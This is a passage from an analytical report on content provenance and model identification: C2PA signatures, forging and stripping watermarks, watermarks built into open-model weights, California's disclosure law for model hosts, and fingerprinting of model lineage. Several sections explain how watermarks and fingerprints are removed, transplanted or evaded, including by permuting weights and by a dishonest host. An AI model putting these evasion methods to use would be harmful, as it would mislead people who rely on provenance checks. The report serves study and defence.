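The Maryland team concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That is sound advice for a court or a platform that has only a downloaded copy and a validator's green tick, but it is too broad for a newsroom that keeps the original file, signs it with a well-protected key and can confirm the date itself. The US government has also been more favourable to C2PA than the paper's NSA co-author. Guidance co-written by the NSA (2025) a year before the paper presented Content Credentials as a way to establish where media came from, and described watermarks and fingerprints as extra layers for recovering those credentials.

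### How a watermark can end up on the wrong content

A signature matches one exact file, so a forger can't move it to another. A watermark has to remain readable in many altered versions of a picture, which makes it easier to forge.

A watermark detector flags only a small fraction of all possible images. Many kinds of damage to the signal will stop it from flagging a marked image, so removing a watermark is much easier than forging one without the key. But a forger can start with any marked image that a company's customers have published, and the more robust the watermark, the more the forger can alter that image and still have it flagged.

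Someone can change the meaning of a passage without removing its green-list text watermark. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 200-token passages contained about 160 green tokens on average, which gives a z-score of 8.5. If someone replaces three words, each replacement can disturb two counts, so the passage loses at most six green tokens and still scores 7.6. If one of the new words is a person's name, the detector would still correctly report that a watermarked model wrote nearly all the text, and readers might blame the model's maker for a libel the model didn't write.

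An image watermark is a faint pattern that may depend only slightly on what the picture shows. If so, the detector may also recognise the pattern when a forger copies it into a different picture. Making the pattern more resistant to removal doesn't help, because the forger wants it to survive too. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites research that demonstrated practical "transplantation" attacks on open-source watermarking tools. Google's SynthID should be a harder target because outsiders can't study its encoder and decoder. Still, anyone can obtain images that carry it, and a public detector lets a forger check whether a copy has worked.

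The best protection against a forged watermark is a link like the one Collomosse and Parsons designed, where the watermark's identifier leads to a stored record that the checker compares with the picture. If someone copied the watermark from a picture of an astronaut onto a photograph of a flood, the identifier would lead to the record for the astronaut picture, and the checker would see that the two don't match. The comparison could still miss a small but important edit to the original picture. A green-list text watermark has no identifier, so a checker has no record to look up.

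Without a matching record, a detected watermark is good evidence that a company's system was involved at some stage, but much weaker evidence that the system produced the part of the content that caused harm.

### When the record and the watermark disagree

A file can have both a valid manifest that presents it as ordinary human work and a watermark that indicates AI. *Authenticated Contradictions* calls this an "integrity clash". C2PA validators don't look for watermarks and watermark detectors don't read manifests, so both can report success even when their results contradict each other.

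| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | No evidence of origin | Evidence of AI, but no history |
| **Valid manifest** | What a checker expects from a signed photograph | Agreement if the manifest discloses AI, contradiction if it doesn't |

Creating the contradiction doesn't require breaking any cryptography. The researchers generated 500 pictures with the open model Stable Diffusion XL, added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, and signed them with manifests that described an edit in a photo editor and left out the AI origin. They also tested pictures that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. A program that read both the manifest and the watermark classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

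The perfect score shows that the comparison is easy when the watermark works. Pixel Seal embeds a 256-bit message, and the researchers counted the watermark as present if at least 192 bits (75%) were correct. If the bits read from an unmarked image were independent coin flips, the chance of getting that many right would be less than one in a quadrillion. But the test used only 500 underlying pictures, and zero errors in 500 independent cases would be compatible with an error rate of about 0.6%. Nobody tried to remove or copy the watermark, either.

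The researchers used a certificate they made themselves, so their manifests were valid but not trusted in C2PA's terms. A real deceiver would need a trusted editing program that failed to record the AI origin. That is quite possible, because if someone has already stripped the picture's manifest, even a program that works correctly has no record of AI to pass on.

The paper blames the specification for not requiring signers to disclose the use of AI. C2PA's guidance is stricter than this suggests. A manifest must indicate whether the signer created the content or opened an existing file, and created content needs a source type. This makes it harder to omit the origin of a new picture, but an editing program can still accurately record that it opened a file of unknown origin.

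The researchers call a file with such a contradiction an "authenticated fake", which assumes that the watermark is right and the manifest is misleading, but there are other explanations. The owner of a real photograph may have erased a litter bin with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then signed the picture in a program that had no record of the edit. Or someone may have copied a watermark onto a genuine signed photograph to discredit it. If platforms automatically labelled every contradiction as fake, they would help that forger. Reporting that the two signals conflict would be more accurate and would show an investigator where to look.

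Comparing the signals could have helped expose the Nikon forgery. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* quotes Horshack as saying the pug picture was made with Google's Gemini, so a checker might have found Google's SynthID watermark in a picture that Nikon's signature presented as a photograph. The watermark may not have survived, however, because Horshack had enlarged the picture with AI and his conversion had reduced it to two tones.

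A careful deceiver would remove the AI watermark from a picture before signing it. The researchers argue that the watermark's absence would be noticeable, but an ordinary photograph has no AI watermark either. The picture would therefore be classified with genuine signed photographs, and the comparison would reveal nothing wrong.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues at Microsoft use the term "reversal attack" for an attempt to make genuine media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear genuine. They call these attacks sociotechnical because they exploit how people understand and use the signals, as well as any technical weakness, so an attacker may not need to forge anything.

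Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of police beating a protester could make a trivial change with an AI editor, such as smoothing a patch of sky, and circulate the new version. The editor would accurately record the AI edit and add its watermark. If a platform then showed an AI label, many viewers might conclude that the beating never happened. Every signal would be correct, but the label wouldn't show that AI changed only the sky.

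For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show which parts of a picture were edited and, when possible, thumbnails of the pictures used to make it. A viewer who could see that the police and the protester had not been edited would have little reason to dismiss the photograph. They also want platforms to let users download the full manifest or explore it in another tool.

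Visible labels are even easier to abuse, since anyone can paste an "AI-generated" icon onto a real picture. Young and colleagues consider attacks on such marks inevitable. To limit the confusion, they want any regulator that requires visible marks to support one standard design that is interpreted the same way worldwide.

An attacker may also want to give a synthetic picture a camera's provenance record. The Nikon flaw made this possible, and it is also possible on a personal computer whose owner controls the signing software. Young and colleagues want certificates to reflect the security a device actually offers, and trust-list operators to update their lists after incidents like Nikon's.

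The checks that would catch each kind of forgery or reversal differ, and most of them need information that isn't in the file.

| Case | Check most likely to catch it | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from a compromised key | Revocation status | Nobody has reported the problem yet |
| Camera signs a picture it didn't take | Firmware testing before release, or a search for an AI watermark | An unknown flaw, or a picture with no watermark |
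| Replaced time-stamp | Comparison with a time inside the signed data | The camera didn't sign a time |
| Changed location | A signature that covers the location | The signer excluded the location |
| Watermark copied to another picture | Comparison with the maker's stored record | The watermark has no identifier |
| AI picture signed as human work | Reading the manifest and the watermark together | Someone removed the watermark first |
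| Trivial AI edit to a genuine picture | A display of the edited area, or the original | The original is unavailable |

Ordinary viewers can't do most of this, so the platform or the maker of the checking tool has to do it for them and decide what to display when a check is impossible. If a validator can't reach the certificate's issuer, for instance, displaying "valid" would hide the possibility that the certificate had been revoked, while "invalid" would let anyone who blocked the connection discredit a genuine photograph. Reporting that the signature is intact but the certificate's status is unknown avoids both errors.

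## What happens when a model's weights are public

Removing or forging a watermark starts with marked content, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can produce content that never had a mark. The code that picks each token adds the green-list watermark and SynthID's text watermark, and this code is separate from the model's weights. A company that offers its model online runs the code on its own servers, where users can't change it, but people who run a model on their own computers can use code that doesn't add a watermark.

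Users can also leave out image watermarks such as SynthID and Tree-Ring without changing the model's weights, because SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures and Tree-Ring sets the random noise from which the generator starts. Signed records are even harder to provide, because a developer can't safely publish its private key with the model, and without that key users can't sign what they generate in the developer's name.

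A company that runs someone else's open model as an online service can still add marks to the output. The EU AI Act's recitals, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), also allow marking in the model itself, which would make compliance easier for companies that build on that model. When people run a model at home, a mark in the weights is the only kind they can't simply leave out.

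### Building a watermark into the weights

One method, watermark distillation, trains a model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. The developer runs the original model with the green-list code on and trains a copy to produce the boosted probabilities without the code. Ordinary sampling from the copy then yields more green tokens than chance would, and the usual detector can count them. Training preserves only part of the signal. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) tested the method in *MarkTune* on the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 76.2% of 200-token news passages, compared with 96.4% for text of similar quality generated with the green-list code on.

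A developer can also change the weights directly, using a secret key. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, do this in the model's last layer, which multiplies a list of numbers *h*, summarising the text so far, by a large matrix *U* to get the token scores. They add a secret matrix Δ*W* to *U* before release, so that

scores = (*U* + Δ*W*)*h* = *Uh* + Δ*Wh*.

The term Δ*Wh* raises the scores of certain tokens, much as the green-list code does. But the boost is part of a multiplication that the model needs to produce any text, and the published file contains only the sum *W* + Δ*W*.

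A matrix can't reproduce the hash that normally chooses the green list, so OpenStamp uses 254 fixed lists. Δ*W* is built to favour the same list whenever the preceding text has a similar meaning, which helps the mark survive rewording. After another AI model paraphrased the text, the detector still found 91% of passages from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B, with a 1% false positive rate.

OpenStamp's detector compares the text's probability under the marked model with its probability under the original. The original weights have to stay secret because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover Δ*W*, the weight change that adds the mark. The method can't mark a model whose original weights are already public, because people could recover Δ*W* or simply use the original.

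GaussMark, an earlier scheme that Block helped to develop, adds a small random number to each weight in one part of the model. These numbers, written together as ξ, are the key. To test a text, the detector computes the gradient *g*, which gives the direction in which small changes to the original weights would make the text more probable. If the text came from a model whose weights had moved by ξ, then *g* should point slightly towards ξ. With σ as the standard deviation of the random numbers, the test statistic is

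ψ = ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ / (σ‖*g*‖),

where ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ is large when the two directions agree and ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length. For text unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. This guarantee is an average over all possible keys. Dao and colleagues' warning about other text watermarks, that a particular key can do worse than the average, may apply here too.

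Stronger noise makes GaussMark easier to detect but damages the writing. MarkTune starts with weak noise and then trains the model to strengthen the signal. The model writes passages, and training adjusts the marked weights to maximise

average ψ − λ × (departure from good text),

where λ sets the importance of quality. "Good text" means human writing or the output of a stronger model. The usual choice would be the original model's output, but staying close to the original would work against the watermark.

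On Qwen3-4B-Base, this training raised the detection rate for 200-token passages from 78.8% with GaussMark to 96.4%, close to the 98.6% that SynthID achieved with its own sampling code. Text quality was no worse than with GaussMark. In one example, a marked passage had a ψ of 4.5, which unrelated text would reach about three times in a million. Short texts are still hard to detect, and the rate for 50-token passages was only 41.4%.

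| Scheme | Change to the weights | What the detector measures | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | Secret matrix added to the last layer | Whether the text is more probable under the marked model than under the original | Estimated from sample texts |
| GaussMark | Keyed random noise added to some weights | Whether the text's gradient points towards the noise | Calculated by formula |
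| MarkTune | Keyed noise, then training to strengthen the signal | The same as GaussMark | Calculated by formula |

OpenStamp has the highest detection rates on unmodified models, at nearly 100% for 200-token news passages even with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It may reduce text quality by more than the minimal amount its developers describe. On four other models, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text, by 15% to 48%. Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed for the two main models.

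### Watermarks in modified models

People often modify an open model before using it, and many common modifications weaken the watermark even when nobody is trying to remove it. Zhao, Wu and Block applied three of these modifications to a model marked with MarkTune.

| Modification | What it does | Passages detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.4% |
| Quantization | Stores each weight less precisely, here in 8 bits, to save memory | 75.4% |
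| Pruning | Sets the least important weights to zero, here a fifth of them | 83.8% |
| Merging | Blends the weights of two models, here in equal parts | 58.4% |

The text remained nearly as good in each case, so users would have no reason to avoid these modifications. Someone who quantizes the model to fit it on a laptop would reduce the detection rate by about a fifth without knowing there was a watermark.

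Quantization isn't always so damaging. Bakshi and colleagues found that OpenStamp still detected essentially every passage after 8-bit or 4-bit quantization. GaussMark, which uses the same test statistic as MarkTune, lost at most about four percentage points in their 8-bit tests. The two teams used different models, so MarkTune's larger loss could come from its training, the model, or the quantization method.

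Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, is a more serious threat. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. The detector still found 100% of news passages from Llama-2-7B, but only 69.9% of its answers to instructions. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 99.8% and 45.4%. The answers matter more because people who fine-tune a model to follow instructions will mostly use it to answer instructions.

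This test was also fairly easy on OpenStamp, since the fine-tuning didn't change the last layer, which contains the watermark. In a separate test of deliberate watermark removal, the researchers retrained all the layers, including the last, on up to 60 million tokens of web text. Detection declined for every scheme, but OpenStamp remained easier to detect than the other three.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tried to make a watermark survive merging by including merges in its training. They start with watermark distillation. At each training step, they blend the model's current weights θ with the original weights θ₀,

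θ_merged = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

where α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. They then adjust θ so that the merged model, and not just θ itself, imitates the watermarked original. The watermark has to be strong enough to survive dilution.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning one marked copy on German and another on mathematics, then merging the two in equal parts. These are the shares of German passages detected at a false positive rate of 1%:

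| Model | Standard distillation | Distillation with simulated merges |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuned on German | 14.0% | 17.1% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 41.4% | 39.8% |
| The two fine-tuned models merged | 21.6% | 70.4% |

With simulated merges, the merged model had a much stronger watermark than either model that went into it, probably because merging dilutes the changes made by each round of fine-tuning, while the watermark has been trained to withstand dilution. But the new method hardly helped against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on German without merging it would still eliminate more than four-fifths of the detections in German.

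Detection of standard watermarks can fall even further when someone merges the marked model with its unmarked original. Scharff and colleagues found that detection fell from about 88% to 7% for one distilled watermark, and from 89% to 34% for GaussMark. With simulated merges, detection of the distilled watermark stayed at about 88%.

Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its built-in watermark needs the key or a public detector to check whether it worked. They also can't easily replace OpenStamp's last layer. When Bakshi and colleagues reset that layer and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 before, so its writing was useless.

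Zhao, Wu and Block say that no built-in watermark is known to survive an attacker who trains a new model from scratch on the marked model's outputs. The watermark did pass to another model in an easier case, where they trained an unmarked copy of Llama-2-7B to match the probabilities of a MarkTune version. The detector flagged 91.6% of the copy's passages. A watermark that transfers this way could implicate the original developer in text from a model that someone else trained and ran.

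### Do unmarked open models make marking pointless?

Sceptics argue that a marking scheme fails if the people it is most meant to catch can avoid it by downloading a free model. They can point out that open models are now nearly as good as the best closed ones, as Scharff and colleagues note, and that nobody can withdraw the unmarked models already in circulation. Even if every new open model had a durable watermark, a person making fakes would need only one older, unmarked model that was good enough.

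Open models can also weaken the marks on other companies' content. A student could have a watermarked service write an essay and then ask an unmarked open model to reword it. Bakshi and colleagues used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for the rewording in their paraphrasing test. People can also redraw a marked picture with an image generator they run at home.

Supporters reply that most people use a few large services and keep the default settings. Marking the output of those services would therefore cover nearly all generated content, and anyone who wanted to avoid the marks would have to install a model or find a website that runs one without them. A professional forger could do that easily, but it may be too much effort for someone who makes a fake on impulse.

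Susser and colleagues expect self-hosted models to produce only a trace of AI content, but they don't base this on a count of that content. Scharff and colleagues report more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, but we can't infer the amount of content from the number of models, because some may produce millions of texts and others none.

Even an exact figure for open models' share of AI content wouldn't settle the dispute. Suppose people make 1,000 AI images, 20 of them to deceive, and 5% of the images come from open models that don't mark their output. If deceivers use these models as often as everyone else does, 19 of the 20 deceptive images have a mark when they are made. If deceivers instead use these models for 80% of their images, only 4 have one. Yet the marked share of all 1,000 images falls only from 95% to 93.5%, a difference a survey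 could easily miss.

Fact-checkers and police could provide better evidence by recording which model made each fake they investigate, when they can find out. Default marks would be very useful if most of the fakes came from the large services, even if every determined forger escaped them. If most came from open models, marks on the large services would still help measure the overall amount of AI content but would rarely help identify a harmful fake.

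Watermarks built into a model's weights would mainly help identify output from people who download a popular model and use it unmodified. Someone who wants to deceive and can choose among several open models would pick one without a watermark. The benefit therefore depends on nearly all capable open models having one, which a single developer can't achieve by adding a watermark voluntarily.

### California's duty on sites that host models

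From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit sites that offer a generative AI system's source code or weights for download to Californians from knowingly offering a system that doesn't place the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), sets no minimum size for such a site, so it would cover a university's download page as well as Hugging Face and GitHub.

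The draft law that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025 covered websites that make AI systems available for use, which would have included online image generators. It would also have banned tools designed mainly to remove disclosures. The enacted law covers downloads instead and does not include the ban.

SB 1000 ended the exemption for smaller systems, so hosts will have to consider weights from any developer in the world. The Build warned of this in *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post written while the bill was pending. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image generator and uploads the result would be a provider under the Act.

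The Act's disclosure rules cover images, video and audio but not text, according to the National Law Review, so the text watermarks described above won't help hosts comply. Those watermarks are more relevant to the EU's marking duty, which includes text. A developer could build a watermark into an image generator's weights, but California's hidden disclosure must also include the time of creation and, according to The Build, a unique identifier.

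A watermark fixed in the weights could identify the provider and the version. It couldn't show when someone generated a picture or give each picture its own identifier, because the developer fixed the watermark before anyone used the model. Only code that runs when the picture is made can supply those details, and the user controls that code.

Whether hosts can meet the duty therefore depends on what it means for a system to place disclosures. If it is enough for the downloaded package to add a complete disclosure by default, developers can include the code and hosts can check for it. Users could still delete the code, but the default would cover those who left it in place. If the disclosure must also be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", no open-weight system can comply. The Build reaches the same conclusion, noting that a user with the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon.

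The August version of SB 1000 applied the disclosure requirement only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The Build argues that this condition either exempts open-weight models from the requirement or leaves them illegal to publish in California. A reasonable reading lies between these extremes. Developers can feasibly ship a model with its marking code switched on, even though they cannot feasibly protect that code from the user, so a host could reject packages that made no attempt to mark their output.

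The word "knowingly" may also discourage hosts from running the checks the law needs. A host could test a popular image generator by making a few pictures and checking them for disclosures, but it may also have thousands of modified versions to test, any of which could have lost the marking code. If it tests a model and finds no disclosure, it knows about the problem and has to act, whereas it can more easily claim ignorance if it never tests.

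Violations cost $5,000 each. The clause that counts every day as a separate violation names AI providers, large platforms and camera makers, but not hosting sites. This limits a host's potential bill, but a site with 1,000 offending models could still owe $5 million if each model counted as one violation.

SB 1000 also led to a dispute over licences. The August text gave developers 72 hours to revoke a licensee's permission after learning that the licensee, if identifiable, had disabled the disclosures. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are meant to be permanent. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misdescribed how such licences work and that the AI systems in question weren't free software. The rule would probably have little effect on open models, because the text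 didn't require developers to monitor licensees, and developers seldom know who has downloaded a public file.

The Build predicts that hosts will respond with automatic filters, blocks on visitors from California, or a rule that uploaders must vouch for their models. The vouching rule would be the cheapest to run, but it would replace a test of the model's output with the uploader's word. Blocking would keep a host within the law but leave the same weights available to everyone outside California.

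## Identifying which model a set of weights came from

Sites like Hugging Face also keep the main public record of lineage, meaning which models were derived from which. An uploader can describe a model in a model card and name its parent in the "base_model" field. If a popular model turns out to have a security flaw, its descendants may have it too, and these records are the easiest way to find those descendants. But as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*, that field is optional and nobody verifies it.

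### What uploaders record

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a model card. Half of the cards had about 240 words or fewer, and the shortest had 11 characters.

Uploaders fill in the parent field less often. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the Model Atlas, an earlier project to map the site, found no stated parent for more than 60% of models. Some of these models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, so a reader who finds the field empty can't tell whether the model is original or an undeclared copy.

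When an uploader does name a parent, Laufer and colleagues found that other parts of the record often change from parent to child:

| Part of the record | Typical change in the child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Different in 15% of cases, and usually less restrictive |
| Task | Different in 23% of cases |
| Languages | Fewer, and more often only English |
| Model card | About half as long, and more often automatically generated |

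The licence changes matter most for accountability. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses, such as making pornography. People who replace it most often choose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which have no such restrictions. Someone who reads only the child model's record may therefore break conditions they have never seen.

Software can fill in some missing metadata. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the licence fields were empty, as were more than half of the fields for how a developer had made the child model from its parent. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from a model's tags and its configuration file, which software needs to load the weights. The predictions raised the number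 of family chains with a known method from 31,795 to 131,788. This helps when uploaders carelessly left fields blank, but it is weak evidence against a dishonest uploader, who can edit tags and parts of the configuration file as easily as a model card.

### Why the weights reveal a parent

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, so two independently trained models end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. The simplest test writes each model's weights as a long list and computes the cosine similarity of the lists *a* and *b*,

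cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖),

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original, the similarity was 0.998. With an unrelated model of the same shape, it was 0.003.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can easily defeat this test. The order of the intermediate numbers inside a neural network is arbitrary, so a person can rearrange them throughout the model without changing its answers. When Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this to Llama-3.1-8B in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, its similarity to the original fell to 0.04.

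Singular values solve this problem. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are the distances from the ellipse's centre to its farthest and nearest points. Swapping the matrix's rows or rotating its output only turns or flips the ellipse, so the singular values stay the same.

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row | Cosine similarity to the original | Singular values |
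|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Rows swapped | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | 0 | 3 and 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | 2.12, −0.71 | 2.12, 0.71 | 0.71 | 3 and 1 |

For a two-by-two matrix, the squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, and the product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant. For all three matrices, the sum is 10 and the product is 3, so the singular values must be 3 and 1.

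The same holds for matrices of any size. The singular values of *M* depend only on *M*ᵀ*M*, and a rotation or reordering *R* satisfies *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, so

(*RM*)ᵀ(*RM*) = *M*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*RM* = *M*ᵀ*M*.

Fine-tuning changes the singular values, but a small change to the matrix can change them only slightly. If fine-tuning adds Δ*M* to the matrix, no singular value changes by more than the largest singular value of Δ*M*.

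### A fingerprint from singular values

Besides rotating or reordering weights, someone can disguise them with changes that cancel each other out. In each layer of a language model, the query and key weight matrices, *W*_Q and *W*_K, together determine how strongly each token attends to the others. Doubling every number in *W*_Q and halving every number in *W*_K changes the singular values of both matrices but not the model's answers. Multiplying by any invertible matrix *C* and its inverse works in the same way.

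Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, avoid this by using the product of the two matrices, in which the disguise cancels out:

(*W*_Q*C*)(*W*_K*C*⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = *W*_Q*CC*⁻¹*W*_Kᵀ = *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ.

For each of the first eight layers, SELF takes the 256 largest singular values of this product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of a related one. This gives a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints, after scaling, and SELF treats a distance below 24 as evidence of descent. These are some distances from Llama-2-7B:

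| Model | Relationship to Llama-2-7B | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | Compressed copy | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tuned for conversation | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Trained on 500 billion more tokens | 12.7 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, before retraining | Cut down to 1.3 billion weights | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Unrelated | 34.5 |

The fingerprint survives compression and extensive further training, but heavy pruning brings it close to the threshold. Zhang, Xu and Zheng also tried to remove the fingerprint through training, but the distance stayed below 17 even after the model's writing had become much worse.

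They then tested SELF on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families. It classified 99.6% of comparisons correctly and found 97.9% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. The main failure was the model dot-v2.7, whose maker had mixed in only a very small share of TinyLlama. The 99.6% figure slightly overstates SELF's accuracy because the researchers chose the threshold of 24 partly for its accuracy on the same collection, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%.

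### Following a prompt through the layers

Another approach is to run both models on the same prompts and compare their internal computations. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer changes. Earlier fingerprints such as REEF compared the hidden states themselves, but Tang and colleagues found that unrelated models often look alike by this measure.

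Part of the resemblance was an artifact of the similarity measure. With 200 prompts and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, it gave purely random data a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. Even with the correction, seven independently developed models had an average similarity of 0.69. The researchers think models trained on similar data learn to represent text in similar ways.

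They therefore compare how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, which they call the computational trajectory. If *h*ₗ is the hidden state before layer *l*, the relative size of that layer's change is

ρₗ = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ‖.

For each prompt and layer, the fingerprint records ρₗ, its difference from the previous layer's value, and the total distance from the starting state, ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*₀‖. Rearranging the numbers in a hidden state doesn't change any of these lengths. The software subtracts the average over all prompts, compares the two models' results, and treats a similarity of at least 0.5 as evidence of descent.

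Tang and colleagues tested the method, TrFP, on 56 models from seven families. It matched all 98 related pairs and none of the 672 unrelated ones. At the same threshold, REEF matched every unrelated pair. REEF would do better with a higher threshold, but on LeafBench it still found only 62.7% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%.

The 672 pairs come from only 21 combinations of families, so they are weaker evidence than 672 independent tests would be. If we count each combination as one independent test, zero errors would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 13%. However, three of the seven families were Qwen models from Alibaba, which should be among the hardest to tell apart.

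The trajectories also remained similar after large modifications. Similarity stayed above 0.99 after further training on up to 700 billion tokens and above 0.88 after pruning. It averaged 0.88 after quantization and 0.81 after merging.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows the method but not the owner's prompts. They trained two models to look different on a substitute set of prompts. Similarity on that set fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, but it never fell below 0.5 on the owner's prompts. This protection lasts only while the prompts are secret, so an owner who has to reveal them in a dispute may not be able to rely on them again.

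An owner who chooses the prompts could also cheat. Zhang, Xu and Zheng showed this with HuRef, an older fingerprint that depends on input text. By searching for a suitable input, they raised the apparent similarity between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%. They didn't try this on trajectories, but a neutral examiner would still have good reason to insist on choosing the prompts. SELF avoids the problem because it uses no prompts.

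### Why a false accusation is worse than a miss

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA, a public tool for checking models on Hugging Face, on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match. A missed match leaves the public no worse informed than before, while a false accusation can damage a developer's reputation within hours.

The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions in a model that may occupy 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with 37 well-known base models. It estimates the probability that the model descends from a given base model by combining four kinds of evidence, including the cosine similarity of the sampled weights and the singular values of some layers.

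Because of the rule about false accusations, the tool reports a match only when this estimate is 90% or more, and calls anything from 50% to 90% suggestive but not conclusive. If it can't compute one kind of evidence, it uses the average value for unrelated models instead, so the gap doesn't count as a sign of copying. An empty parent field never counts against an uploader. Even for a strong match, the tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the other model.

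In a test on 13 real models with well-documented parents, modelDNA identified the right parent for every model and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66. Two other models were left out of the main test because the tool was expected to abstain on them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported the difference in layers and found no match.

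The test is too small to show that the tool is safe to use on the whole site. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 3%. Even if that rate were only 0.1%, checking each model against 37 base models would falsely match about 3.6% of original models, assuming independent errors.

modelDNA can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. Because merging averages the parents' weights, a sample *y* from the merged model is approximately the same weighted average of the parents' samples *x*ᵢ:

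*y* ≈ Σαᵢ*x*ᵢ, with Σαᵢ = 1.

The tool searches for the shares αᵢ that fit best. For Monarch-7B, modelDNA recovered shares of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 that the developer had published. But it did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge, because the three parents together removed only 22% of the mismatch left by the closest parent alone. The tool requires 30%, since adding an irrelevant second parent can remove about 25%. This threshold is meant to prevent false accusations, but here it caused the tool to miss a real merge.

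### Tests that use only a model's answers

A company that runs a model as an online service usually doesn't let outsiders see the weights or hidden states, so testers have to rely on the model's answers.

Some tests try to identify a model by its natural habits. *AdaptPrint* (2026) generates its questions during the test instead of using a fixed list. It asks the service to continue its own answers, follows up on them, and then checks how consistent the responses are with those of known models. The paper reports that the method works across different hidden instructions and settings, which matters because a company can easily change a model's tone with either.

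A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a particular strange answer to a secret question. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same answers to several such questions, so a few matches are strong evidence. But later modifications to the model can erase the fingerprint. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) tested two planted fingerprints on 48 modified models and recovered the secret answers 52% and 58% of the time.

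Three methods that read the models' internals identified the right family every time. One of them, developed by the researchers, compares a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. Comparing these methods with secret-answer tests isn't quite fair, since choosing the best match among six families is easier than producing an exact secret answer. But the results suggest that failing to get a secret answer from a model is poor evidence that the model is original.

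Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten answer-based fingerprints against a dishonest company hosting the model. Its attacks evaded nine almost completely and the tenth about two-thirds of the time, while the model remained useful to customers. The study didn't test fingerprints that examine the weights.

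In response, designers have made planted fingerprints harder to erase. *KinGuard* (2026) teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of isolated questions and answers. Its fingerprint survived fine-tuning better than the older fingerprints in the comparison, one of which disappeared completely. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) divides the fingerprint into separate parts. When an attacker obtained half of the secret questions and trained the model to forget them, the success rate on those questions fell to zero, but the others still provided evidence.

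These results only partly answer the objection. They cover attempts to train a fingerprint out of the model, but a dishonest host also controls every answer that leaves its servers.

### What a student model keeps from its teacher

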